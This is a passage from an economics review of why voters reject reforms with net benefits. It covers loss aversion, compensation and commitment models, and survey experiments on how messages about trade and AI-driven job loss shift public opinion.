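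Even this test doesn't isolate status quo bias, because the other two motives also favour keeping a reform once it exists. Repealing the 80/20 reform would take $2,000 from most people and return $5,000 to a few. With λ at 2, someone who didn't know which group she was in would value repeal at minus $2,200. Someone who follows the rule against doing harm would also have reason to oppose repeal, because it hurts the majority. Status quo bias can also arise without any of these motives, as Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed with a model of voters who don't know whether they will win or lose from a reform.

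Experiments can better separate inertia from loss aversion by varying how people choose. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) lists six features of experiments that make people look loss averse, including presenting the safe option as the status quo. Zeif and Yechiam tested this feature by asking some participants to accept or reject a bet, which makes having no bet the status quo, and asking others to choose between the bet and getting zero. The average λ was 1.00 in the first group and 0.84 in the second, so part of what researchers measure as loss aversion may be a reluctance to change anything.

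To separate loss aversion from the moral rule against doing harm, a researcher could raise the gain. In the 80/20 example with λ at 2, a loss-averse voter would accept the reform once the gain passed $2,500. A voter who thinks it wrong to impoverish a fifth of her neighbours might still refuse at $25,000. The researcher could also ask someone the reform would neither help nor hurt, such as a pensioner. If she votes no, loss aversion about her own money can't be the reason. The moral rule also explains, more easily than loss aversion does, why people who feel safe in their own jobs worry about everyone else's.

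Baron and Jurney showed that the same person can call a reform beneficial and vote against it. That finding doesn't depend on a representative sample, because each participant gave both answers. But none of these experiments can show how many citizens hold each motive. Students who answer a notice on a campus walkway aren't a random sample of the public, and even a random sample of 51 people would have a margin of error of about 14 points on a single percentage.

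Hypothetical choices are a smaller problem for studying votes than for studying purchases, because one vote among millions almost never changes the result, so a real voter can also follow a principle with almost no consequences for herself. The larger difference between the experiment and a real vote is that Baron and Jurney's participants read that the benefits would come. A government or company that proposes a real reform must first persuade people that the benefits will come, while opponents, parties and newspapers dispute it.

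## Economic models of why voters reject gains

Voters can reject a reform even when nobody disputes its benefits. Economists have modeled several ways this can happen, and most of their models assume that voters look after their own incomes, calculate correctly and feel no loss aversion. If such voters would reject a reform, its rejection is weak evidence that people are loss averse.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

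In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed what is now the usual economic test of a reform. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. A technology that gives 900 people $100 each and costs 100 others $500 each passes, because each winner could hand over $56, enough to repay the losers, and keep $44.

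Kaldor deliberately left compensation to politicians. He thought economists could show that repealing Britain's Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, would raise total income, but not whether the landlords should be compensated. Hicks later argued that if a society adopted every change that passed the compensation test, almost everyone would probably be better off in the long run. That is plausible when losses are small and fall on different people each time, but a typesetter who loses her trade at 55 may not work long enough to benefit from the next ten reforms.

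When the typesetter decides how to vote, she compares her life with the reform to her life without it. A payment that winners could make but don't make changes neither, so it gives her no reason to agree, whereas an actual payment would. Jain and Majumdar (2016) point out in *State capacity, redistributive compensation and the political economy of economic policy reform* that any reform that could leave everyone better off should go ahead if governments can compensate the losers, but that many states have limited power to identify the winners and tax them. Forecasts of how rich AI will make the world help to show whether it would pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, but not who would pay the typesetter.

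### Few losers against many winners

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives one reason why people who would lose from a change often manage to block it. Suppose a sugar tariff costs ten million households $5 a year each and earns a thousand growers $40,000 each. Abolishing it would save households $50 million and cost growers $40 million. A grower will pay for a lobbyist, but a household won't spend an evening writing letters to save $5. Each household would also get the cheaper sugar whether or not it joined the campaign, so it has a reason to leave the work to others. Olson's theory predicts that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake will organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake, and that policies which favour the small groups will survive.

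Olson's argument explains lobbying better than it explains public opinion. Answering a poll takes no organisation, and in a referendum the 900 winners would outvote the 100 losers. AI also partly reverses the roles. The companies that expect to profit are few and rich, while the junior analysts who may lose by it work for thousands of employers. On Olson's reasoning, we should expect strong lobbying in favour of AI and poorly organised unease against it. The neighbours of a data centre are an exception, since they live in one place and share a complaint.

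### A majority that votes against its own gain

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed how a reform can fail even if most voters would gain. Suppose 100 people vote on a reform. Forty already work in the industry that will benefit, and they know they will each gain $1,000. Of the other 60, twenty will move into that industry and also gain $1,000 each, while forty will each lose $1,000. None of the 60 knows whether she will gain or lose.

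The reform would leave 60 people better off and bring a total gain of 20. But each of the 60 unsure voters has one chance in three of winning and two in three of losing:

1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1 = −1/3

Each expects to lose a third, so the reform fails by 60 votes to 40. This result doesn't depend on any voter making a mistake. The voters give gains and losses equal weight, don't mind risk, and know that the total gain is 20 and that a majority would support the reform once it was in place.

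Publicising the total gain would not change the result, because everyone already knows it. If each voter were told whether she would gain or lose, the 20 future winners would switch sides and the reform would pass 60 to 40. But the 60 current opponents would have reason to vote against even a study that told them this, because it would lead to a reform that each of them expects to lose from.

A bigger gain could win over the unsure voters. If each winner gained 2 instead of 1, those voters would expect to break even, and any more would make them vote yes. At a gain of 2 each, the total would be 80, four times the original. Like loss aversion, the model therefore explains why voters refuse a modest net benefit better than why they refuse an enormous one. Fernandez and Rodrik likewise conclude that a large reform may succeed where a small one fails, but add that this may not hold for people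 who dislike risk, because a large reform also raises the stakes.

In the full model, which concerns a cut in tariffs, the uncertainty arises because workers must pay for retraining before they find out how well they will do in the growing industry. They know what share of people will succeed, but not whether they will be among them.

Uncertainty can also help a reform pass. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, scaled to 100 voters, 10 people know that they will gain 3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 3 and 70 will lose 2/3, but nobody knows who is in which group. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.15, so everybody votes yes. Once the 70 losers find out that they have lost, they can vote to repeal the reform. If voters reject a reform, however, those who would have gained never find out, so voters have no reason to reconsider. This difference produces the bias towards the status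 quo.

In a reply, Ciccone (2001) questioned how strong that bias is. A reform draws people into the activities it benefits, which gives them a reason to vote to keep it. So uncertainty may make a reform more likely both to pass and to last. Theory alone can't settle which effect is larger, because that depends on how many people gain and how much.

Fernandez and Rodrik's model predicts that support will rise after a successful reform, once the winners know who they are. Fernandez and Rodrik cite South Korea and Taiwan in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments opened these economies to trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's firmest defender. These cases fit the model, but they are all reforms that lasted. Loss aversion would also produce the same shift in support, because exporters who are used to open markets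 would see closing them as a loss.

### Promises that winners can break

The winners in the 100-person vote could offer to share their gains. If each of the 60 paid two thirds of their gain, the 40 losers would get back everything they had lost, and each winner would keep a third. An unsure voter would then expect to gain a ninth of a winner's original gain, and the reform would pass unanimously.

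Once the reform is in place, though, the winners outnumber the losers 60 to 40 and can vote to keep the money. Fernandez and Rodrik mention this temptation as a limit on what compensation can achieve. This is a commitment problem, since a promise of later compensation is hard to believe when nothing forces the winners to keep it. An unsure voter gains a ninth if the winners pay and loses a third if they don't, so she should vote yes only if she thinks they are more than 75% likely to pay.

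| Offer | Each of the 40 sure winners | Each of the 20 later winners | Each of the 40 losers | What an unsure voter expects | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No compensation | +1 | +1 | −1 | −0.33 | fails 60–40 |
| Full compensation, certain to arrive | +0.33 | +0.33 | 0 | +0.11 | passes 100–0 |
| Full compensation, with an even chance of arriving (average results) | +0.67 | +0.67 | −0.50 | −0.11 | fails 60–40 |
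| Payment of 0.4 to every unsure voter before the vote takes effect | +0.40 | +1.40 | −0.60 | +0.07 | passes 100–0 |

The last offer avoids the commitment problem because the sure winners pay upfront, so nobody has to trust them to pay later. It is also the cheapest way to win the vote, and costs them less than full compensation would. But it doesn't make good all the losses, because the 40 people who agreed to a fair gamble and lost are still worse off.

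Jain and Mukand's *Redistributive Promises and the Adoption of Economic Reform* (2003) models what happens when voters decide on compensation after the reform. In the model, according to Rubinchik-Pessach and Wang's *Does It Take a Tyrant to Carry Out a Good Reform?* (2005), people resist because they don't know who will hold power later, and therefore whether the compensation will arrive. Econoclasm's *Political Economy of Reform* (2008), a short guide on an economics blog, says that a reform that raises total income can pass if voters can choose compensation afterwards, but, oddly, a reform that benefits the majority still can't.

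Suppose instead that only 5 of the 60 unsure voters will win, gaining 7 each, while the other 55 lose 1 each. The total gain is still 20, and an unsure voter still expects to lose a third before compensation. But the 55 losers will now be the majority after the reform, so they can tax the 45 winners to compensate themselves. Everyone can see this in advance, which makes the promise of compensation believable, so the 60 vote yes.

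If this is right, people should object less to a technology that enriches a few than to one that enriches a small majority, provided that the losers keep political control and can tax the winners. But rich winners may buy influence or move their profits abroad, and a country whose clerks lose their jobs to software from California may be unable to tax the winners.

The model also implies that a reform can lose support because it succeeds. Jain, Majumdar and Mukand (2013), in *Walk the Line*, consider a two-stage reform. If the first stage creates many winners, the people still waiting to benefit may fear that the second will leave the winners in control and end compensation. They may then vote against the second stage, even though it would raise total income. Jain and colleagues use this to explain case studies collected by the political scientist Susan Stokes, including Peru in the 1990s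 and Argentina from 1989 to 1996, where opposition to economic reforms grew even as wages and output improved. Another explanation, from prospect theory, is that people who have escaped a crisis have less reason to gamble. Evidence on whether the new opponents were worried about compensation would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Groups that fear losing power

A group strong enough to block a new technology should usually be strong enough to let it in and tax the proceeds. *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) tries to explain why some groups block it anyway. It argues that powerful groups do so when a technology threatens their political power, because without that power they can't make anybody compensate them. Groups that lose only money rarely succeed in stopping a technology. The Luddites, for example, had little political power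 and failed.

In one model, a monopolist also controls the government. Suppose it earns 10 from its old technology, collects 20 in taxes from citizens, and could collect 15 in tax from a rival with better machines. Blocking the rival costs 1. If the monopolist has a 90% chance of staying in power either way, blocking is worth 0.9 × 20 + 10 − 1, or 27. Letting the rival in is worth 0.9 × (20 + 15), or 31.5, so the monopolist lets it in. If equally productive machines would instead cut the monopolist's chance of staying in power to 50%, letting the rival in is worth only 17.5, so the monopolist blocks it.

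Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that elites resisted railways where they feared losing political power, not just income. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856, while the Habsburg empire had 1,357 and the Russian empire 501. Landowners in all four stood to lose income from industrialization, which raised wages and lowered land rents. In Britain and Germany, they expected to keep their political influence and did not resist. German landowners later used that influence to get tariffs on farm imports. In Russia and Austria-Hungary, absolute monarchs and landed elites feared that railways would bring revolution, and Russia changed its policy only after losing the Crimean War. Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation speculative, and a comparison of four countries that also differed in wealth and geography can't establish it.

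The model predicts that guarantees of continued power will reduce resistance more than offers of money will. It concerns elites, and most citizens can't block a technology by themselves, but the link between power and compensation also applies to ordinary voters. Workers can press for a share of the gains partly because employers need them, and a technology that replaces them weakens their bargaining power just when they need it. A worker could therefore believe that abundance is coming and that today's executives mean to share it, but still doubt that anyone will have to share it once her labour is no longer needed.

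### Loss aversion in trade policy

Models with calculating voters do not easily explain why governments protect declining industries more than growing ones. In the standard lobbying model, by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, a growing industry should get more protection, because a higher price is worth more to a firm that sells more. *Trade Policy and Loss Aversion* (Freund and Özden, 2008) changes this model by adding an extra penalty when people's income from their industry falls below what they are used to.

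Suppose steel has sold for $400 a tonne and the world price slips to $390. A tariff that restores the old price spares steelworkers a loss they would feel strongly. It creates little waste, because such a small price change hardly affects what people buy and make. The government in the model therefore offsets the fall completely, which Freund and Özden call compensating protection. If the world price keeps falling, the waste grows faster than the tariff, while each further dollar of loss hurts the workers a little less than the last. Eventually, the government lets the domestic price fall and reduces the tariff.

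The model predicts that protection will rise and then fall as an industry declines, and that a tariff will be hard to remove once people are used to it. In a draft from 2005, Freund and Özden point to American sugar. Import quotas had kept its price above 20 cents a pound since 1985, while world prices were low and volatile. In steel, the older integrated mills asked for protection when prices fell, but the growing minimills, which used newer electric furnaces, refused to join them. Steel is stronger evidence for the model than sugar, because higher prices would have helped both kinds of mill, while Olson's theory could explain sugar just as well.

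The draft also reports a survey of 303 visitors to the Mall in Washington in 2004. Each person read about a tariff that would make a product cost $40 instead of $30:

- 60% supported the tariff when it would prevent a $20 million loss and a 10% pay cut.
- 37% supported it when it would raise profits by $20 million and pay by 10%.
- 61% wanted to keep an existing tariff when removing it would cut profits by $20 million and pay by 10%.

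The last two groups were choosing between much the same outcomes, so the starting point mattered. But the visitors were judging other people's pay, so their answers could reflect the rule against doing harm rather than loss aversion. The model also leaves out loss aversion about prices, so it gives extra weight to a steelworker's pay cut but not to a higher price for a shopper's car. Including loss aversion about prices could weaken the case for protection.

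Tovar (2009), in *The effects of loss aversion on trade policy*, similarly found that with enough loss aversion, governments give more protection to industries whose profits are falling. Tovar's dissertation, which has the same title, estimated from data on protection that losses count about twice as much as gains, close to the figure from early experiments with bets. That estimate depends on the model being right. If declining industries get help for some other reason, such as sympathy or because lobbying is their best remaining option, the estimate of loss aversion would include that effect too.

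### Whether people vote on their own income

Nearly all these models assume that people vote for whatever makes them richer. Meya, Poutvaara and Schwager (2015), in *Pocketbook Voting and Social Preferences in Referenda*, tested this assumption on students who voted on whether to collectively buy discounted flat-rate tickets for public transport and culture. They used records of each student's ticket use to calculate who gained. In every referendum, a majority voted in line with their own financial interest, and students who stood to gain a lot were much more likely to vote. Altruism and concern for the public good also affected the results.

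Students could easily work out what a bus ticket was worth to them. Ordinary elections cover many issues at once, and in a later version of their paper Meya and colleagues cite a review of more than 400 studies that found little evidence that people vote in their own financial interest. AI policy looks more like ordinary elections, because few people can calculate what it will do to their income. The polls on AI and jobs also suggest that many people make sociotropic judgements, based on the effects on society as a whole, which a model of self-interested voters leaves out.

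Concern for others could get the reform passed in the 100-person vote. The average gain across all 100 people is 0.2. An unsure voter would vote yes if she gave that average a weight of more than five eighths and her own expected loss the rest. Paetzel, Sausgruber and Traub (2014) found something like this in a voting experiment based on Fernandez and Rodrik's theory. Many participants who stood to lose voted for a reform because it raised the group's total payoff, which reduced the bias against reform. But many who would probably gain voted against it because it increased inequality. A larger total would help persuade voters who care about the total, but those who object to inequality would want to know how far the losers fell behind.

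## Experiments that tell people about the benefits of trade

Researchers have tested most directly with trade whether hearing about the benefits of a change wins people over, mainly through survey experiments.

### Benefits that people believed without changing their minds

In the summer of 2003, interviewers asked Americans by telephone whether they favoured "increasing trade with other nations" (Hiscox, *Through a Glass and Darkly*, 2006). Among those who heard only the question, 71% said yes. A second group first heard that many people believe trade creates jobs and lets Americans buy more kinds of goods at lower prices. Their support was 66%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A third group first heard that many people believe trade leads to job losses and exposes American producers to unfair competition, and their support was 54%. Support was 52% among those who heard both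 arguments, so mentioning the benefits did not offset the effect of mentioning the losses.

Hiscox concluded that many surveys overstate Americans' hostility to trade because their questions mention threatened jobs. A post on the economics website Econlib (2006) was gloomier, arguing that if people become more protectionist after hearing both sides, free debate favours protectionism.

Hiscox did find one message that raised support for trade. Some respondents also heard that almost all American economists support more trade, and that over a thousand of them, including every living Nobel laureate in economics, had signed a letter urging more trade with neighbouring countries. Support was 72% among these respondents and 61% among the rest. Among people who heard the argument about job losses, the endorsement raised support from 54% to 73%. It gave them no new reason to favour trade except that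 experts did, so many of them were evidently willing to trust the experts' judgement.

In 2018, researchers ran a similar experiment in eighteen Latin American countries as part of the Latinobarómetro, a regular opinion survey. One version of the question asked about increasing trade so that prices fall and people have more products to choose from. According to *Trade Attitudes in Latin America* (2019), this wording left support unchanged, while a version that mentioned lost jobs reduced it sharply.

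The Latin American respondents who heard about trade's benefits for prices and variety became more likely to believe in those benefits, but not more likely to support trade. This suggests that the argument didn't fail simply because they already knew about the benefits. Their response resembles that of the students who called a reform beneficial and voted against it.

The same survey gives some reason to doubt Econlib's conclusion. Rodríguez Chatruc reports in *How Do Pro- and Anti-Trade Messages Affect Public Opinion?* that people who heard about both the benefits and drawbacks of trade reacted less negatively than people who heard only about lost jobs.

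### Texts on benefits that raised support for import limits

A benefits argument can also do worse than fail. Alfaro, Chen and Chor (2026), in *Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy?*, found a backfire effect, meaning that a message moved people away from the view it argued for. They surveyed about 18,000 Americans between 2018 and 2022. The control group read nothing, while others read a few sentences about economic research, with a chart. There were four main texts:

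- Imports from China were a major cause of the fall in manufacturing employment.
- Those imports let the United States specialise in services, which helped to increase the total number of jobs.
- Those imports made goods such as computers, furniture and clothes cheaper.
- The tariffs of 2018 raised prices and cost Americans $1.4 billion a month in real income.

Participants then answered five questions on trade policy, which Alfaro and colleagues combined into a single measure of protectionism. The table compares each group with the control group. The first two columns of results are in percentage points and the last is in standard deviations. "Unclear" marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

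| Text | Want more limits on imports | Want more free trade agreements | Combined protectionism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imports cost manufacturing jobs | +8.1 | −3.9 | +0.18 |
| Imports helped to create jobs | +1.6 (unclear) | −0.4 (unclear) | +0.06 |
| Imports lowered prices | +5.5 | −0.2 (unclear) | +0.09 |
| Tariffs raised prices | +3.5 | −0.4 (unclear) | +0.08 |

The three texts in favour of trade made people more protectionist on the combined measure, by a third to a half as much as the text on lost jobs did. Their readers also had a less favourable view of trade's effect on most Americans. But these shifts were small. If views followed a bell curve, the average reader would be more protectionist than 52% to 54% of the control group. Readers also supported signing new free trade agreements about as much as the control group did.

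Alfaro and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The effect was no weaker among people who correctly remembered whether they had read about jobs or prices. Removing the word "cheaper", which might suggest poor quality, made no difference, and neither did replacing China with "the rest of the world".

Alfaro and colleagues think that a text about trade reminds people of what they already fear about it. Suppose a man believes that Chinese imports cost Americans their jobs, and then reads that those imports made computers cheaper. Reading about imports makes him think about jobs, and he ends up surer of his original view. Alfaro and colleagues call this prior-biased updating. If he simply weighed the evidence, he would come to like trade slightly more.

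The backfire effect came from two groups. People in the first group spent less time than most on the screen with the text. They tended to be less politically engaged and seem to have answered with whatever came to mind. The second group was Republicans who spent longer reading. Their party had turned against free trade under Donald Trump, and they became more protectionist whichever text they read.

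Democrats who spent longer reading moved the other way after the texts in favour of trade, although only the effect of the text on new jobs was even weakly distinguishable from chance. Each of the four texts therefore widened the gap between attentive Republicans and Democrats, by 27% to 44%. But people chose how long to read, so the comparison can't show that making the inattentive group read more carefully would have prevented the backfire.

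Alfaro and colleagues also checked whether Republicans reacted badly because they distrust academic economists. They asked people who had put import limits among their three preferred policies to rate possible reasons for that choice from 1 to 5. Among those who had read texts in favour of trade, "not persuaded" by the information was one of the lowest-rated reasons, while competition for American jobs and imports from countries such as China scored highest. Attentive readers of the text on cheaper goods, for example, gave job competition 4.3 and not being persuaded 3.3. Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to agree that the information had failed to persuade them.

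Distrust is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but a score of 3.3 still leans slightly towards agreement, and people don't always know why they hold an opinion. The control group also gave jobs and China as its main reasons, so these answers show what people who want import limits worry about, but not that the texts made anyone worry more.

The texts in favour of trade may also have contained bad news. *How Employment Framing Affects Trade Preferences* (Rodríguez Chatruc, Stein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the American text on new jobs may have made readers think of import competition. Replacing China with "the rest of the world" doesn't answer this objection, because readers still learned that imports had risen substantially.

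### Job gains, job losses and compensation

Rodríguez Chatruc and colleagues tested simpler messages. In a 2021 telephone survey, interviewers asked 27,310 people in eighteen Latin American countries whether they supported expanding or restricting trade. In the control group, 81% supported expanding it. The other respondents first heard one of four messages:

- Expanding trade may reduce jobs at firms that compete with imports. Support was about 6.5 points lower than in the control group.
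- Expanding trade may reduce those jobs, but suppose the government compensated the workers. Support was 8.5 points lower.
- Expanding trade may increase jobs at firms that export. Support was about 3.5 points higher.
- Restricting trade may reduce jobs at firms that export. Support did not change.

The third message is a rare example of a stated benefit that persuaded people, and it was about jobs rather than lower prices. In the control group, too, support for trade correlated more strongly with the belief that it creates jobs than with the belief that it brings more variety at affordable prices.

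The message about job losses moved support almost twice as far as the message about job gains, but this isn't clear evidence of loss aversion. With 81% already in favour, at most 19% were left for the message about job gains to persuade. It won over nearly one in five of them, while the message about job losses put off only about one in twelve supporters.

The fourth message is a better test. It warned about the jobs that less trade would destroy, as Hiscox had suggested supporters of trade might do better to do. If people are loss averse, this warning should persuade them more than the promise of new jobs, but it persuaded them less. Perhaps respondents didn't think anybody was about to restrict trade, so the loss didn't feel real. But that can't explain the American result on tariffs, because that text described a loss that had already happened and it still backfired.

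Rodríguez Chatruc and colleagues had expected the mention of compensation to soften the bad news. They suspect that it drew attention to the harm or made people think about who would pay. Doubt that the government would keep its word doesn't explain the results well, because the message lowered support more in countries where people trust the government more. In Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Honduras, mentioning compensation did soften the effect of the news of job losses. The message included no amount, duration or guarantee, so the experiment is a weak test of what a detailed offer might achieve.

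The message about job gains had more effect on people who already viewed trade negatively. The opposite happened with attentive Republicans in the United States. But respondents could only say whether they wanted to expand or restrict trade, so the survey would have missed any opponents who became more firmly opposed.

Longer explanations may also work better than short ones. In *Understanding of Trade* (2023), the economist Stefanie Stantcheva used videos about an imaginary country to test how people reason about trade. According to Alfaro and colleagues, a video on how trade makes an economy more efficient raised support for trade, while one that emphasised the risk to jobs lowered it. When Stantcheva combined the efficiency explanation with the point that some people lose, viewers also wanted more redistribution. Alfaro and colleagues suspect that their own texts, about American workers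 and prices, stirred up political loyalties that an imaginary country does not.

### What a short text can measure

People in the American surveys spent about half a minute reading the text and gave their opinions within minutes. An experiment like this works well for comparing arguments but much less well for predicting the effect of a campaign, in which people hear rival arguments for months from politicians they already like or dislike. Alfaro and colleagues did not survey the same people again, so their results can't show whether the backfire effect lasted.

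The size of an effect also depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. The warning about lost jobs cut support in Latin America by about 25 points in 2018 but only 6.5 in 2021. Rodríguez Chatruc and colleagues note that the 2018 survey put the argument inside the question, which may have made it harder to ignore. They also note that the pandemic and the US-China trade war may have changed people's views between the two surveys.

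Support for limiting imports depends on whether people have to choose it over other policies. When Alfaro and colleagues asked Americans whether they wanted more limits on imports, 57% to 62% said yes, depending on the year. When people had to pick three policies out of eight, only 23% to 28% included import limits, and about twice as many chose a higher minimum wage or better education and training.

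A more basic limitation is that these experiments tell people about a benefit without providing it. A family that reads about lower prices may reasonably wonder whether its own bills have fallen. The experiments can therefore show that telling people about a benefit often fails to win their support, but receiving the benefit might still win it.

### Effects on the country and effects on oneself

The American texts mostly described what trade had done for the country, and that may be what people care about. *Support for Free Trade* (Mansfield and Mutz, 2009) analysed two national surveys of working and temporarily unemployed Americans. If people judged trade by their own income, workers in exporting industries would support it more than workers whose employers compete with imports. Highly skilled workers would also support it more than less skilled workers, because economists expect trade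 to raise highly skilled workers' wages in a country like the United States.

Mansfield and Mutz found little evidence of either pattern. Opinions depended much more on how people thought trade had affected the American economy as a whole. People most often said that trade had made no difference to their own family's finances. Alfaro and colleagues' experiment also offers little evidence that self-interest shapes opinions, since manufacturing workers' reactions to the text on lost manufacturing jobs were not clearly different from other people's.

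Such sociotropic judgements need not be generous. Mansfield and Mutz think people rely on them because they find it hard to connect their own finances to a policy but learn a good deal about the national economy from the news. A woman who loses her job may not blame the government for that, but may well blame it for rising unemployment. People who thought less of other ethnic groups, or who wanted the United States to stay out of world affairs, were also less likely to support trade. According to Good Authority, a political science website, college graduates are no more likely than other people to support trade once Mansfield and Mutz account for these attitudes.

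Diana Mutz developed the argument further in her book *Winners and Losers* (2021). *The Politics of Trade*, a review of the book, describes her finding that Canadians were less competitive, less ethnocentric and less likely to oppose trade than Americans. Any Americans who see trade as a contest may not be satisfied to learn that it makes their country richer if they think China gains more.

However, the link between people's opinions and their view of the national economy is a correlation. Someone who dislikes trade out of prejudice or party loyalty will probably also say that it hurts the country. The Latin American experiment provides better evidence that such beliefs matter. Messages about jobs changed people's beliefs about employment and their support for trade, and Rodríguez Chatruc and colleagues estimate that the change in beliefs explains roughly a third to a half of the change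 in support. That estimate assumes that no unmeasured factor influenced both beliefs and support.

If people mainly judge trade by its effect on the country, doubt about their own share of the gains can't explain much of their opposition. They may still doubt that the gains reach people like them, or the places they know. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The Importance of Race in Attitudes Toward Trade and Globalization* reports that the industry a person works in doesn't predict her views on trade, but the kind of work common in her area does. A nurse in a factory town might accept that imports lower prices and create service jobs, but still oppose them because the plant down the road closed. She might also think cheaper shirts can't make up for what her neighbours lost, which would fit the weak response to arguments about prices.

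Self-interest can still matter when people know whether a change will help or hurt them. *Economic Self-Interest, Information, and Trade Policy Preferences* reports that information about the likely benefits of trade made Tunisian workers in exporting industries more favourable to it. There was little sign that people judged trade by its effect on the country as a whole. Those workers could see that they stood to benefit, whereas an American who reads that trade has increased the total number of jobs can't tell whether she will get one of them.

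## Experiments on automation and AI

People who dislike imports may be objecting to foreign competition, so arguments that fail to win support for trade might still win support for machines. Experiments on automation and AI can test this because the competitor is no longer foreign. Some also show people exact gains and losses side by side, which the trade experiments rarely did.

### Good and bad news about AI

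In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) studied people who help decide whether a workplace uses AI. In November 2025, 1,995 managers in the United States and Britain watched one of three videos, each about two minutes long. One summarised research on how AI raises productivity, another summarised research on how it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

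The video on displaced workers reduced managers' intentions to adopt AI, and their willingness to argue for it at work, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of those who watched it scored below the control group's average. The productivity video had no detectable average effect, and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 0.2 standard deviations.

The productivity video told most managers what they already believed, so this result doesn't show that bad news is inherently more powerful. Before watching anything, over 70% viewed AI positively, about three quarters said their teams used it at least a few times a week, and only 13% expected it mainly to displace workers. Among managers whose teams rarely used AI, the productivity video increased willingness to argue for it by about 0.2 standard deviations. Merritt and colleagues also found an increase among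 managers with less authority over technology and those whose executives supported AI less. These findings lend some support to Huang's view that people need to hear more about the benefits. But even where teams rarely used AI, the effect was only about half that of the bad news.

The managers who saw the video on displaced workers also planned to hire less, by 0.2 standard deviations. A wish to protect their staff from AI would not alone explain this. Merritt and colleagues think the video made managers more inclined to leave things as they were. Managers may also have thought it unwise to recruit people whose work AI might soon do.

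Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested messages on the general public. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. The control group read nothing, and the others read one of three statements by a fictional politician:

- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI.
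- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain, and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers.

Everyone then answered whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. In the control group, 64% said yes. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7, and the balanced one raised it by 4.0. As in Hiscox's trade experiment, hearing about both gains and losses shifted opinion in the same direction as hearing about losses alone, but by less.

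The pessimistic statement had a larger effect than the optimistic one, even though it had fewer people left to persuade. The optimistic statement won over a net of about one in 25 of the 64% who wanted intervention, while the pessimistic statement won over nearly one in five of the remaining 36%.

The question may still have understated the effect of the good news. The optimistic politician also promised to intervene by promoting AI, and this statement raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points. Someone who became enthusiastic about AI could therefore have answered that politicians should intervene.

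There was no sign of the backfire effect that Alfaro and colleagues found for trade. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic beforehand, while the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists, so both moved people towards the middle. One possible reason is that few respondents had a party position to defend, since Battiston and colleagues found little about AI in party platforms at the time. This could change as parties take positions on AI.

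### Calming opponents without gaining supporters

Battiston and colleagues also offered participants a choice of three petitions on Change.org, one matching each of the three statements. In the control group, 45% said they would sign one, with 17% choosing the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one.

The optimistic statement reduced the share of people willing to sign any petition by 3 points, mainly because fewer chose the pessimistic petition. It didn't increase support for the optimistic petition. The balanced statement reduced the share willing to sign any petition by 3.5 points, and the pessimistic statement had no clear effect on that share.

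The promise of abundance therefore made some opponents less willing to act, but it didn't make anyone more willing to campaign for AI. Less resistance is weak evidence of consent, particularly since the balanced statement, which warned of possible job losses, reduced resistance just as much. The reduction might still satisfy a company that only wants to avoid organised resistance.

Most of these choices were also only intentions. About 3% of participants later signed a petition on the website, and Battiston and colleagues could not tell which statement each signer had read. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. When 2,991 participants answered a second survey about two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on their policy views.

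### News about one's own job

The politician's statements did not clearly change people's estimates of their own chance of losing a job. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, tried to change those estimates. In spring 2022, they asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were, within ten years, to lose their job or fail to find one because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35%.

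About half the workers then learned the average estimate that people in similar jobs had given in an earlier survey. A lorry driver who put her risk at 20% might learn that other drivers put theirs at 45%. This would be bad news for her but good news for a driver who had said 70%. The figure only described other workers' fears, so it was not a forecast in the usual sense.

Bad news increased demand for redistribution. Workers who saw a figure 50 to 100 points above their own estimate wanted average income tax to be 4 points higher and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) more than twice as large. Few workers can have received such a shock, because most people's estimates were much closer to the figure they saw. Bad news also made workers more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation. Good news had little effect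 on most of these answers.

Golin and Rauh also varied the stated source of the figure. Some workers read that it came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, and others that it came from people like them. The second version had only a slightly larger effect on views about redistribution, so distrust of experts doesn't explain much here. Distrust of AI companies could matter more, since they have products to sell, unlike the Oxford economists.

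The workers who wanted more redistribution weren't necessarily against automation. Someone who fears losing her job may still accept the technology if she expects enough support afterwards. The experiment shows that fear raises demand for protection, but it did not measure whether workers thought firms should be allowed to automate.

Reassuring people about employment in general has a less predictable effect. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) surveyed 5,147 workers and jobseekers in the United States and Germany in early 2019. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment. One group read that such technology does not necessarily reduce employment, along with evidence from a 17-country study in which robots had not changed total hours worked.

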